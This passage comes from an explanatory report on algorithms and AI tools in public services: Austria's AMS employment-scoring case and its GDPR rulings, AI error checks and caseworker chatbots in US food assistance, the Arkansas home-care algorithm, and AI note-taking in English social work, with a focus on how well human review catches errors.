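- education, occupation and previous career
- health impairments and caring responsibilities
- the regional labour market and how long AMS had been handling the case

It left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing. It also reduced education to three levels.

The result put each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. Unlike Fribourg, AMS intended to give the most support to the middle group. People with low chances could still get 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The two services could have made the same prediction about someone and reached opposite decisions about how much help to offer. Which decision is better depends on who benefits most from the help, which a prediction of how long someone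 will be unemployed does not measure.

On paper, advisers had considerable discretion. They were supposed to use the score as a starting point for a conversation, assess the person's prospects with them, and record any disagreement. The adviser had the final say on the person's group.

The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020. It argued that the system lacked a proper legal basis and made automated decisions, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows only in limited cases. The authority accepted that AMS's internal rules left the decision to advisers, but objected that nobody outside AMS could enforce those rules and that advisers with less time for each conversation might routinely adopt the score.

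The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020 because the advisers had the final say. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment, relying on a ruling the EU's Court of Justice had issued two weeks earlier about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Banks formally decided whether to grant a loan, but they refused almost everyone whose SCHUFA score was too low. The EU court held that calculating such a score is an automated decision if someone else's decision draws heavily on it.

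The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same reasoning to AMAS. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established how much weight advisers gave to other information, so it had to reconsider the case.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. PPC Land reports that the court found advisers' involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive". Advisers could, and in some circumstances had to, depart from the score. They could see an explanation of the score and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices also tracked how often advisers changed the result, so that managers could step in if someone accepted every score.

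These safeguards are sensible, but AMS never made AMAS compulsory, so the court could not examine how advisers would have used it across the country with full caseloads. Any useful evidence from the pilot has probably been lost. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes AMS's head, Johannes Kopf, as saying that the ban forced the service to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, and that most of an investment of about €2.5 million was lost as a result. He says AMS will not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead.

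Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal but that the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

### What an override rate can show

Austria was right to track changes, but a manager would need to know how to read the figures. In an invented example, two offices each receive 1,000 computed categories, of which 100 are wrong, and changing a wrong category always corrects it. Each office changes 50 of the 1,000, an override rate of 5%.

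| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong categories changed | 45 | 5 |
| Right categories changed | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong categories left at the end | 60 | 140 |

The override rate does not measure whether staff improve on the computer's categories. Staff in office A removed 40% of the errors. Staff in office B changed categories more or less at random, which made the results worse than if they had kept the computer's choices.

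The share of categories that staff change can, however, set an upper limit on how many errors they correct. If staff change 1% of categories and an independent check finds that 10% of the system's categories were wrong, staff cannot have corrected more than one error in ten. A low rate of changes is therefore a serious warning when the system is known to make many mistakes.

Checking decisions is harder in a job centre than in a benefits office. An auditor can compare a benefit payment with payslips, but no document shows which employability category someone belonged in. The time it took to find work is an imperfect guide, because the category may have affected the help the person received. Two experienced advisers could assess a sample of job seekers without seeing the computed category, and the agency could review the cases where both advisers disagreed with the computed category.

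If advisers often move people to a group with more support but rarely to one with less, they may be correcting a model that assigns too little support or getting round a shortage of training places. If one office stops moving people between groups in the month it receives a new target, the target is a more likely reason than a sudden improvement in the model.

The software in Fribourg showed caseworkers predictions but did not recommend anything, so every decision was formally their own and there was no override rate to measure. The canton could find out what effect the predictions had only by counting meetings and comparing people whose caseworkers saw a prediction with people whose caseworkers did not.

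## Food assistance in the United States: AI error checks and advice for caseworkers

In Fribourg, a performance index seems to have influenced how caseworkers used a prediction. The United States Congress has put similar pressure on states by charging them for mistakes in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps about 36 million people buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, while the federal government has historically paid for all the benefits. From October 2027, many states will have to pay a share of the benefits, and some are buying AI to catch mistakes before the money goes out.

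### How the error rate becomes a bill

Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of households that receive SNAP, go through their files, interview them again and work out what they should have received. Federal staff then recheck about half of the sample, according to the State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)*. The rate is:

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

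The payment error rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. If one household gets $100 too much and another gets $100 too little, the total error is $200. Small differences don't count, and the limit in fiscal year 2024 was $56 (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). The rate does not measure fraud, and most errors are unintentional.

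A 2025 budget law, H.R. 1 (also called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act), ties each state's share of the cost to this rate.

| Payment error rate | State pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | Nothing |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% of benefits |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% of benefits |
| 10% or more | 15% of benefits |

The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, and 35 states could have to pay based on that year's figures. Florida, at 12.97%, could owe $1 billion, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

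A small rise in errors can move a state into a higher band and greatly increase its bill. Michigan's error rate was 9.89%, and *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) puts the state's possible bill at $300 million. If that is 10% of benefits, Michigan pays out about $3 billion in benefits a year. Another $3.3 million in errors would then raise its rate to 10% and add roughly $150 million to the bill.

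The charges begin on 1 October 2027, but Michigan expects its share to depend on its error rate for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. A tool introduced in 2027 would come too late to change that rate. States with the highest error rates get up to two more years before they have to pay. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* calls this delay unfair to states that make fewer errors.

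A Senate committee has approved a bill that would delay the charges for every state until October 2028 and raise the maximum share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026).

### A lower rate without better payments

The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. It does not rise when a state wrongly turns away an eligible family or when a family waits months for the right amount.

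In an invented example, a state pays 10,000 households an average of $200 a month. Its errors come to $140,000 a month, or 7%. A thousand of these households have complicated cases, perhaps because their wages change every week, and account for $60,000 of the errors. The state could correct $24,000 worth of errors, half overpayments and half underpayments. Or it could demand more documents from the households with complicated cases and cut off the 500 that fail to produce them in time, although all 500 are eligible.

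| Each month | At first | After correcting errors | After cutting off 500 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Errors | $140,000 | $116,000 | $110,000 |
| Payment error rate | 7.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| State's share | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Eligible households cut off | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Both methods bring the error rate below 6% and save the state the same amount, but the second corrects no payments and costs eligible families $100,000 a month. This can happen without anyone in the state government intending it, because asking for more paperwork looks diligent.

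Federal quality control also covers refusals. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services tells residents that its reviewers check whether it was right to deny, suspend or end benefits. But these mistakes are counted in a separate measure, and the new charges depend only on the payment error rate.

SNAP enrolment has already fallen sharply. More than 167,000 people in Michigan, including over 53,000 children, left the program between June 2025 and August 2026, according to the Detroit Free Press' *More than 167,000 Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (2026). Policy experts mostly blame new work requirements and red tape, and AP (2026) gives similar reasons for the losses nationwide, along with administrative backlogs. There is no evidence that AI caused these losses, but they make AI errors harder to notice. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*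 (2026), Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, advises agencies to watch for sudden drops in eligibility as a sign that a system needs correcting. This sign is of little use when enrolment is falling for other reasons.

### What the states have bought

Most of what outsiders know about the new tools comes from an investigation by the news outlet Proof News, which Blake summarises in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

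| State | Tool | Reported cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which looks for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case | Not given | In use |
| Nevada | SAS Payment Integrity for Food Assistance, which gives possible errors a risk score | About $1 million | In use |
| West Virginia | The same SAS product | Nearly $900,000 | Fully running by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning from a vendor the state had to choose by 1 September 2026 | $4 million | Funded |

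Michigan's tool combines AI with fixed rules and runs on a Google platform. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could manually review only a small number of cases, but the tool would let the department scan all of them. When it flags a discrepancy, an eligibility specialist decides what to do. In Nevada, caseworkers use the scores to choose which cases to check first. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say the software assists caseworkers and does not replace them.

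Few results have been published. Michigan reported 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, which is less than $9 per review. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links the same $150,000 to about 1,500 reviews, or $100 each. Neither figure shows how many of the potential errors were real, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English.

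SAS says its product helped Nevada staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. Nevada says the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but the state could know this only if it had checked a sample of the denials that followed a flag.

There is also some confusion about what the tools detect. Knezek told senators that Michigan's tool would find the cases most likely to contain a payment error, then described them as "most likely for fraud", according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). His department says most payment errors are unintentional. A caseworker who takes a flag as a sign of dishonesty, rather than a possible typing mistake, may treat the family more harshly.

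Michigan has reason to be careful with that distinction. In 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that treated even minor discrepancies in unemployment claims as fraud. Like Robodebt, it averaged people's income. The state charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation in the first two years. When it later reviewed 22,000 fraud findings, it concluded that 93% involved no fraud. People had to appeal to get a human to look at their case. The new tool is safer because staff see the case first, but an error before payment can leave a family without food money while they sort it out.

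### What a simulation can and cannot settle

Chohlas-Wood used federal audit records to simulate three ways of choosing what staff should check before payment. In the first, a risk score picks out cases likely to contain an error, but staff have to find it themselves. In the second, generative AI reads the documents and flags a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. The third combines the risk score and the AI flags.

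In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started with error rates of 6% or more. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. AI flags alone did worst because some errors, such as a job the applicant never mentioned, leave no trace in the documents.

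Chohlas-Wood assumed that an AI system would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that staff would correct 80% of the real errors flagged, spending five minutes on each flag. No AI system read a case file in the study. Under these assumptions, each correction takes about eight minutes of review. An ordinary check takes ten minutes per part of the file and corrects the errors there half the time. If one in five of the parts checked contains an error, each correction takes 100 minutes. Much of the AI's advantage therefore comes from the study's assumptions.

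The conclusion about cost holds under many changes to the assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood's alternative scenarios keep the share of correct flags at 80%. If only 20% were correct, a correction would take about 31 minutes, still much less than 100 minutes. The state would save money, but four in five flags would cast doubt on a correct case. Michigan has not disclosed its share of correct flags, which matters far more to applicants than to the budget.

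States could measure an AI tool's accuracy without a new study, because they already have a random sample of cases that auditors have examined thoroughly. An agency could run its tool on those files as they stood before payment, then count how many flags were right and how many errors the tool missed. It should do the same with a sample of refused applications. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing AI flags with human assessments first, then running pilots that also measure delays and demands for documents.

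Such a comparison should include simpler methods. One state projected that short checks on cases chosen by three simple rules would cut its error rate by about a quarter. Workload also causes mistakes. U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* describes a worker with more than 2,000 assigned tasks. Someone with that workload may not have five minutes for each flag, and a poor tool would add more tasks.

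### Chatbot advice in Los Angeles

AI may also prevent mistakes earlier, by helping caseworkers understand the rules. Gosciak and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide claims.

The researchers wrote 770 multiple-choice questions based on common SNAP errors, and former or current auditors checked the answers. Each caseworker answered 45 questions between May and July 2025, without looking anything up. A control group of 31 got no advice, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that some caseworkers saw only correct suggestions and others saw suggestions that were right barely half the time.

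| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Good advice from a chatbot helped caseworkers a great deal, but a nearly perfect chatbot was hardly more useful than a fairly good one. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot still got only 65% right, because they often rejected correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this leveling off an "AI underreliance plateau".

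Wrong advice made caseworkers much less accurate. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right without advice and 73% with a correct suggestion. An incorrect suggestion lowered the score without advice by about 18 percentage points, to roughly what they would have scored by guessing.

The harm was greatest on easy questions, where 75% of answers were right without any advice. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, to about 85%, but an incorrect one cut it by about 50 points, or around two-thirds. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right on more than 80% of easy questions to do more good than harm. This is a rough figure, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The real chatbot that the company Nava built for Los Angeles caseworkers got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a smaller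 set of questions that it had to answer in its own words. It may do better on easy questions than on hard ones, but an agency should check that before relying on the average.

Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and years of experience made little difference to their scores. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Accepting 70% of suggestions from any chatbot means rejecting good advice when the chatbot is excellent and accepting bad advice when it is poor.

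Unlike the participants in the Dutch experiments, the Los Angeles caseworkers had no contrary evidence in front of them, only their memory of complicated rules. That suggests giving staff something to check the advice against. Government Executive (2026) reports that Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are piloting a tool that answers policy questions with cited sources and leaves the eligibility decision to the caseworker. Citations may help, but the Los Angeles experiment did not test them, and a caseworker with a long queue may not click on them. More than a third of that experiment's participants failed a difficult attention check.

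The experiment also provides little evidence about speed. Caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, but they did not have to write their own prompts. State eligibility staff, who know SNAP better, might gain less from correct advice and spot more of the wrong advice.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40%, but this is a relative increase. Average accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, which is 21 percentage points, or about 43% of the starting level. The average also depends on how many caseworkers the researchers assigned to each level of chatbot quality. In the same evaluation's 14-week pilot under real working conditions, use of the chatbot tended to decline over time.

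### How Arkansas cut home care by algorithm

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people would get from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until then, nurses had used their judgement to set the hours. Nurses still carried out the assessments, but the algorithm used the answers to put each person in a category that determined their hours.

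Thousands of people lost hours of care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with daily tasks such as food preparation and hygiene, went from 56 hours a week to 32. "I think a person should be there making the decisions," she says in The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025).

Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state, told Axios that it had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half, nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked, so he worked it out himself. The litigation also revealed that the software used a version of the calculation that left out diabetes problems. It handled cerebral palsy incorrectly too, which mostly reduced people's hours. A nurse who could still change the result might have caught some of these errors at the first visit.

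In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the department had not properly notified the public and invited comments before adopting it. The order protected people from further cuts under that system, but it did not depend on whether the hours were right, so a state could satisfy such a ruling by adopting an equally bad algorithm through the correct procedure. As with Robodebt, people had to go to court to stop a system whose faults the agency could have found by testing.

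### People at every stage, and what they cost

De Liban later drew on this experience in *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide for agencies. The two wrote it for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports people who challenge automated benefit cuts. *Rethinking the Loop* argues that putting one person at the end of an automated process is not enough.

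The first recommendation is to ask whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and not to use one if it isn't. People who receive benefits should have a say in that choice and in the system's design, use and oversight. While the system is running, staff should take part in individual decisions, with information they can understand and enough time to disagree. Somebody must also have the power to change, suspend or end the system. Agencies should create dedicated jobs for this work and keep training the people in them, because one course does not eliminate automation bias.

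American law generally entitles people to notice of a benefit decision, an explanation and an appeal hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that these officers often defer to the algorithm, or have no other standard to apply because it has replaced the old criteria. An agency therefore has to keep a standard of need that a person can apply without the algorithm.

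These recommendations are sensible, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research has not established which kinds of oversight work best in benefits programs or what training reviewers need. They ask agencies to monitor whatever oversight and training they choose.

The cost of human review is easier to justify in SNAP than usual because of the money at stake. Agencies buy these systems to handle large volumes with fewer staff, and having a person properly examine every case may use up the savings. But Chohlas-Wood puts a state's share of review costs at $30 an hour. At that rate, Michigan could spend an hour on each of 100,000 flagged cases for $3 million, or 1% of the $300 million it may have to pay. Skimping on oversight can also be expensive, since litigation over MiDAS has cost Michigan $75 million.

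States may find it harder to recruit experienced reviewers, who are scarce, than to fund them, even though states must now pay 75% of SNAP's administrative costs instead of 50%. They also have much less reason to pay for reviewers to look for wrongful refusals than for overpayments. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* argues that politicians can easily count money saved and violations found, but not harm prevented. Correcting an overpayment lowers the error rate and may save the state millions, while finding that a family was wrongly refused adds to the state's spending and does not lower the rate. Congress could reduce that imbalance by penalizing states for wrongful refusals, which federal quality control already samples.

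## AI note-taking in English social work: checking records and training staff

In English social work, AI now writes part of the case file, whereas the American food assistance tools look for mistakes in files that people have written. A social worker records a conversation with a family or an older person, and software turns it into a transcript, a summary and sometimes a draft assessment. The best-known product is Beam's Magic Notes, though some councils use Microsoft Copilot or tools from their existing software suppliers.

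Councils have adopted AI faster than they have planned for it. In late 2025 the Local Government Association, which represents them, surveyed English councils about technology in children's services, and 110 of 151 replied. Mondaq's *Children’s Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing* reports that 79% were using AI in those services, but only 4% had an AI strategy specifically for children's services. Only 7% had no AI strategy at all, so most presumably rely on a general one, which may not much help someone checking a note about a child at risk.

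### From the visit to the case file

Newcastle City Council has published a record of how its adult social care staff use Magic Notes. The software produces a draft transcript and summary of each recorded conversation. Staff can review and edit them on a website, then copy or download them into the council's case management system.

Errors can occur at every step. In an invented example, a social worker visits an older woman who says, "I can't wash on my own. I can do it when my daughter is there to hold me."

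| Step | Possible error | Why a reader may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The microphone misses the daughter saying from the next room that her mother fell last week | Nothing in the text marks the gap |
| Transcript | "I can't wash on my own" becomes "I can wash on my own" | The sentence is fluent and plausible |
| Summary | "She can wash when her daughter is there" becomes "She can wash" | The remaining words are close to what she said |
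| Draft assessment | "She is independent with personal care" | It reads like a professional's conclusion |
| Case file | The social worker pastes in the draft uncorrected | Later readers may not know that software wrote it |

The council might then decide that she needs no help with washing. If she asks for a review a year later, the next social worker will probably start from the file and may think that her condition has suddenly got worse or that she is exaggerating.

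Comparing the summary with the transcript would reveal errors in the summary and the draft assessment, but not earlier errors, because a summary can accurately reflect a wrong transcript. To find a mistake in the transcript, the social worker has to remember the conversation or listen to the recording. If the microphone missed something, the social worker has to rely on memory or handwritten notes.

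Newcastle states that it does not use the output for automated decision-making. This is fair, since a person still decides what care to offer, but that person may know the woman only through her file.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. In a webinar transcribed as CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, he argues that his council is collecting the same information as before and does not use the software to analyse it. The comparison fits the transcript but not the summary, because summarising an hour's conversation involves choosing what to leave out, which a typist doesn't do.

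### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The most detailed evidence on how staff use these tools comes from *Scribe and Prejudice?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law, the researchers worked with 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. They interviewed 39 people. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that these included managers and technical experts as well as social workers, although press reports often describe all 39 as social workers.

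Most of those interviewed said the tools saved time. Some halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one interviewee who no longer turns on a laptop at weekends, after years of often working into the early hours. Another used the time to message children about their day at school instead of contacting them only when the law required it. Many also said they listened better when they didn't have to take notes.

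Even enthusiasts had seen the software add false information. One social worker found that a draft mentioned signs of suicidal thinking, although the client had never talked about suicide. The social worker deleted the passage before it reached the council's system. In another case, the check missed the errors, and a child's file contained wrong names or a passage about somebody's cat.

Distortions in a record can be harder to spot than invented details. One record focused on the weather or the family's pets instead of how distressed a child was by the parents' arguments. Some social workers found the drafts too formal, and one called the tool's way of referring to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. The wording matters because some of these children will ask to see their files as adults.

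A distortion may also be impossible to detect from a single record. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of bias in these tools, but a social worker who reads that a woman "manages well" cannot know whether the software would have written the same about a man. The council could check by swapping the sex in a few hundred old case notes, summarising both versions and comparing the summaries. Transcription needs a similar test with different accents and speech patterns, since Bruff cites academic evidence that it works less well for people with speech impediments or a first language other than English.

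The social workers interviewed had no shared idea of what checking a draft means. Some went through each draft line by line and took so long that they saved no time. Others read it for two minutes, looked for glaring errors and pasted it into the system. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but several had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' records. Some interviewees had probably missed errors in their own records, unless the institute happened to interview only careful social workers.

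The study cannot show how common serious errors are, because the researchers interviewed people and did not compare records with recordings. Individual social workers can't easily judge this either, because each sees too few drafts. If one draft in 500 contained a serious fabrication, a social worker who produced five drafts a week would come across one about every two years, and in the meantime could easily conclude that the software doesn't invent things. At the same rate, a council with 300 regular users, as Dumfries and Galloway has, would get three a week.

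### Swindon's 63%

The government's main example is a pilot in Swindon. Nineteen social workers in adult care used Magic Notes in 184 meetings between April and June 2024, according to BBC News' *AI software a 'game changer' for social workers*. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that the tool cut administrative time by 63%. It also gives average times for a Care Act assessment, in which a council works out what care and support an adult needs.

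| | Before | With Magic Notes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 67% |
| Writing up | 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 62.5% |
| Both | 5.5 hours | 2 hours | 64% |

The 63% almost certainly covers only the time spent writing up. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) applies it to the time spent compiling assessments and logging case notes. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* reports an average saving of 2.5 hours per assessment, which is the difference between 4 hours and 1.5 hours.

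The shorter conversation is therefore a separate result, and it is odd to count it as a benefit. Reducing paperwork was meant to give social workers more time with people, yet the person being assessed got an hour less. Staff may have used the saved time to see people more often, but the published figures do not show this.

Less note-taking can explain some of the difference. Morgan says his staff used to spend 30 to 40% of some complex meetings taking notes. Even if Swindon's social workers had spent 40% of a 90-minute conversation that way, that would account for only 36 minutes of the 60-minute difference. The pilot may have involved simpler cases, or staff may have stuck more closely to the headings in the new template. A half-hour assessment could suit someone who is tired of questions, but it could also end before someone who is ashamed of not coping has admitted it.

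The government's press release does not state whether the 1.5 hours for writing up includes checking the draft. If checking is not included, the saving depends heavily on how social workers check the draft.

| How the social worker checks | Total time for writing up | Reduction from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the draft for two minutes | about 1.5 hours | 62% |
| Listens again to a 30-minute recording | 2 hours | 50% |
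| Listens again to a 90-minute recording | 3 hours | 25% |

Even with the most thorough of these checks, AI note-taking saves a useful amount of time. A council could therefore require much more checking than a two-minute read, provided it has not already filled the saved time with extra visits.

The pilot was also small, with social workers using the tool in fewer than ten meetings each, on average. If every meeting saved 2.5 hours, each social worker gained about 24 hours over three months, or a little under two hours a week. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a pilot with 20 staff in children's services, in which practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week. Somerset's staff may have used the tool far more often, but the two estimates are too far apart for any council to plan its staffing around either.

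Swindon also used two report templates developed for the council, according to *Magic Notes for adult social care* by Socitm, an association for public sector technology staff. If the old forms were longer or clumsier, the new templates may account for some of the time saved. Beam calls the evaluation independent, while Socitm credits it to Swindon itself. The evaluation may have been independent of the supplier, but Swindon was not a neutral judge of a popular tool it had just tried.

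According to Socitm, the evaluation measured time savings and surveyed practitioners. Neither would show whether the assessments were accurate, whether people agreed with what the council had written about them, or whether they got the care they needed. Swindon could have checked accuracy by asking experienced social workers to listen to, say, 40 of the recordings and list the important facts, then counting how many were in the file. It could have done the same with 40 assessments written without AI, since people also forget and mishear things. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether AI has made the records better or worse.

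Most councils in the Ada Lovelace study had the same priorities as Swindon. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's view that current approaches to ethics and evaluation are "limited and light-touch". Managers told the researchers they were under pressure to prove a saving. One wanted to know whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. A few councils with more resources measured other things, and some asked people with experience of care for their views.

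### What the people being recorded think

For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which English carers read about a care needs assessment. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. A third version described the same tool but did not mention a check.

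The carers rated the third version much lower on almost every measure of fairness. They were broadly happy with the AI tool when someone checked the summary. They rated that version above handwritten notes for transparency and for giving the council enough information to decide fairly, but below them for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

Meers told the CELCIS webinar that people "really, really don't like it" when there is no human in the loop. But the third version did not say that nobody checked the summary, so the experiment shows how people react when a council doesn't mention checking. Councils can win people's approval by promising a check, but those people can't know whether the social worker will spend two minutes or an hour on it.

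Some people may not want to be recorded. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute about children who disliked the device because it reminded them of police interviews. Other social workers said they would never use it with someone who had paranoia or schizophrenia. Suppliers, councils and other organisations also raised consent and mental capacity with the Social Care Institute for Excellence (*Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report*, 2026). Someone who depends on the council for care may also find it hard to refuse a recording.

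### What a social worker has to be able to do

Checking an AI draft takes different skills from writing a note. A writer decides what matters and records it, while a checker has to find errors and omissions in a text that already reads fluently. The table divides checking into six abilities and suggests how a council could test each one.

| Ability | A possible exercise |
|---|---|
| Compare a draft with its source | Find the one fact that differs between a recording and its summary |
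| Notice an omission | Read a draft from which the trainer has removed a child's most important remark |
| Recognise an unsupported inference | Point to the words in the transcript that support "independent with personal care" |
| Explain a disagreement | Write down why the draft is wrong, so that a colleague who was not there can follow |
| Correct the record | Find and fix an error that has already spread to two other documents |
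| Report a fault | Send the council enough detail to look for the same error in other files |

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Social workers can check for them by writing down the main points straight after the visit, before opening the AI draft, and then comparing the two. This takes a few minutes and works even if the microphone missed something. Reading the draft first is riskier, because a plausible account can easily replace their own memory of the conversation.

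Staff need a different habit to catch unsupported inferences. If a man who looks after his wife says "I can't go on like this", an AI draft might record his exhaustion as suicidal thinking. The social worker who heard him can tell the difference. A manager who approves the assessment later cannot, but can ask which words in the transcript support the claim. In Dumfries and Galloway, first-line managers do an extra quality check, mainly to make sure that records are personal to the family and don't look AI-written, so an inaccurate record can still pass.

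Explaining a disagreement also protects the person being assessed. She may insist she can manage the stairs when the social worker thinks she can't. The file should contain both views and the reasons for them, but an AI summary may merge them into one confident sentence.

The last two abilities are easy to neglect because they help other people's cases more than one's own. A social worker who corrects a sentence the software invented protects one client. If she also reports it, the council may find that the software makes the same mistake whenever someone mentions medication, for example, and can look for it in files that colleagues read less carefully.

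### What is known about training

There is little evidence that current training produces these abilities. Social Work England, which regulates the profession, commissioned a literature review and a study of how social workers use AI. *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that the study included interviews, focus groups and a survey with 203 responses, 155 of them from social workers. The responses are enough to learn what worries people, but too few to estimate how well prepared the profession is. The Ada Lovelace interviews also suggest that people tend to judge their own checking poorly, so a survey of their confidence could not replace a test of how well they check.

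Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that AI made specifically for social work is too expensive for many care providers, so access is unequal and the benefits are inconsistent. Staff whose employers cannot afford such a tool may have to check the output of a general one, which is less tailored to how care records should be written.

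Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they had not had enough training to benefit from the tools. Dumfries and Galloway provided better training than most. It made training compulsory for 1,100 staff but let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 now use it regularly. This approach is sensible because staff who distrust the software can learn its faults without having to depend on it. However, attendance figures don't show how much staff learned.

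The National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* credits 22 councils with testing its learning resources for children's social workers and helping to make them practical. Such feedback improves training, but to find out whether the training works, a council would have to test staff on drafts with planted errors before and after they take it, and compare their results with those of colleagues who had not yet taken it.

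### When training is the wrong remedy

Social workers may miss errors because they lack skill, time or authority, and training addresses only the lack of skill. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure increased the influence of AI advice even on medical professionals. Social workers also have the same disincentive to find errors as the participants in *Bias in the Loop*, because each mistake they notice in a draft gives them more to rewrite.

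A council could separate these causes by planting ten errors in a record and testing how many a social worker finds in an hour and in ten minutes. If she finds nine in an hour but only five in ten minutes, another course is unlikely to help her much, but a smaller caseload might. If she finds only five even with an hour, she needs training. If she finds nine in the test but her real files still contain many mistakes, the council should look at what happens to her corrections, or whether she has been told to use the tool for conversations where it works badly.

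Authority includes being able to leave the software switched off. Staff in Dumfries and Galloway can do so, and Morgan told them from the start that the council was not trying to save money. He knows of other areas that have used the time saved to give social workers more cases. One social worker in the Ada Lovelace study was seeing four times as many people a month. That could greatly benefit people on a waiting list, but the social worker would also have four times as many drafts to check.

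### Whether relying on the tool weakens the skill

The Council of Europe's worry about lost skills is plausible for note-taking. Deciding what to write down is part of how a social worker makes sense of a visit, and a worker who stops doing it may get worse at noticing when a summary has missed the point. Some interviewees in *Scribe and Prejudice?* already worried that the tools took away their professional judgement and their own voice.

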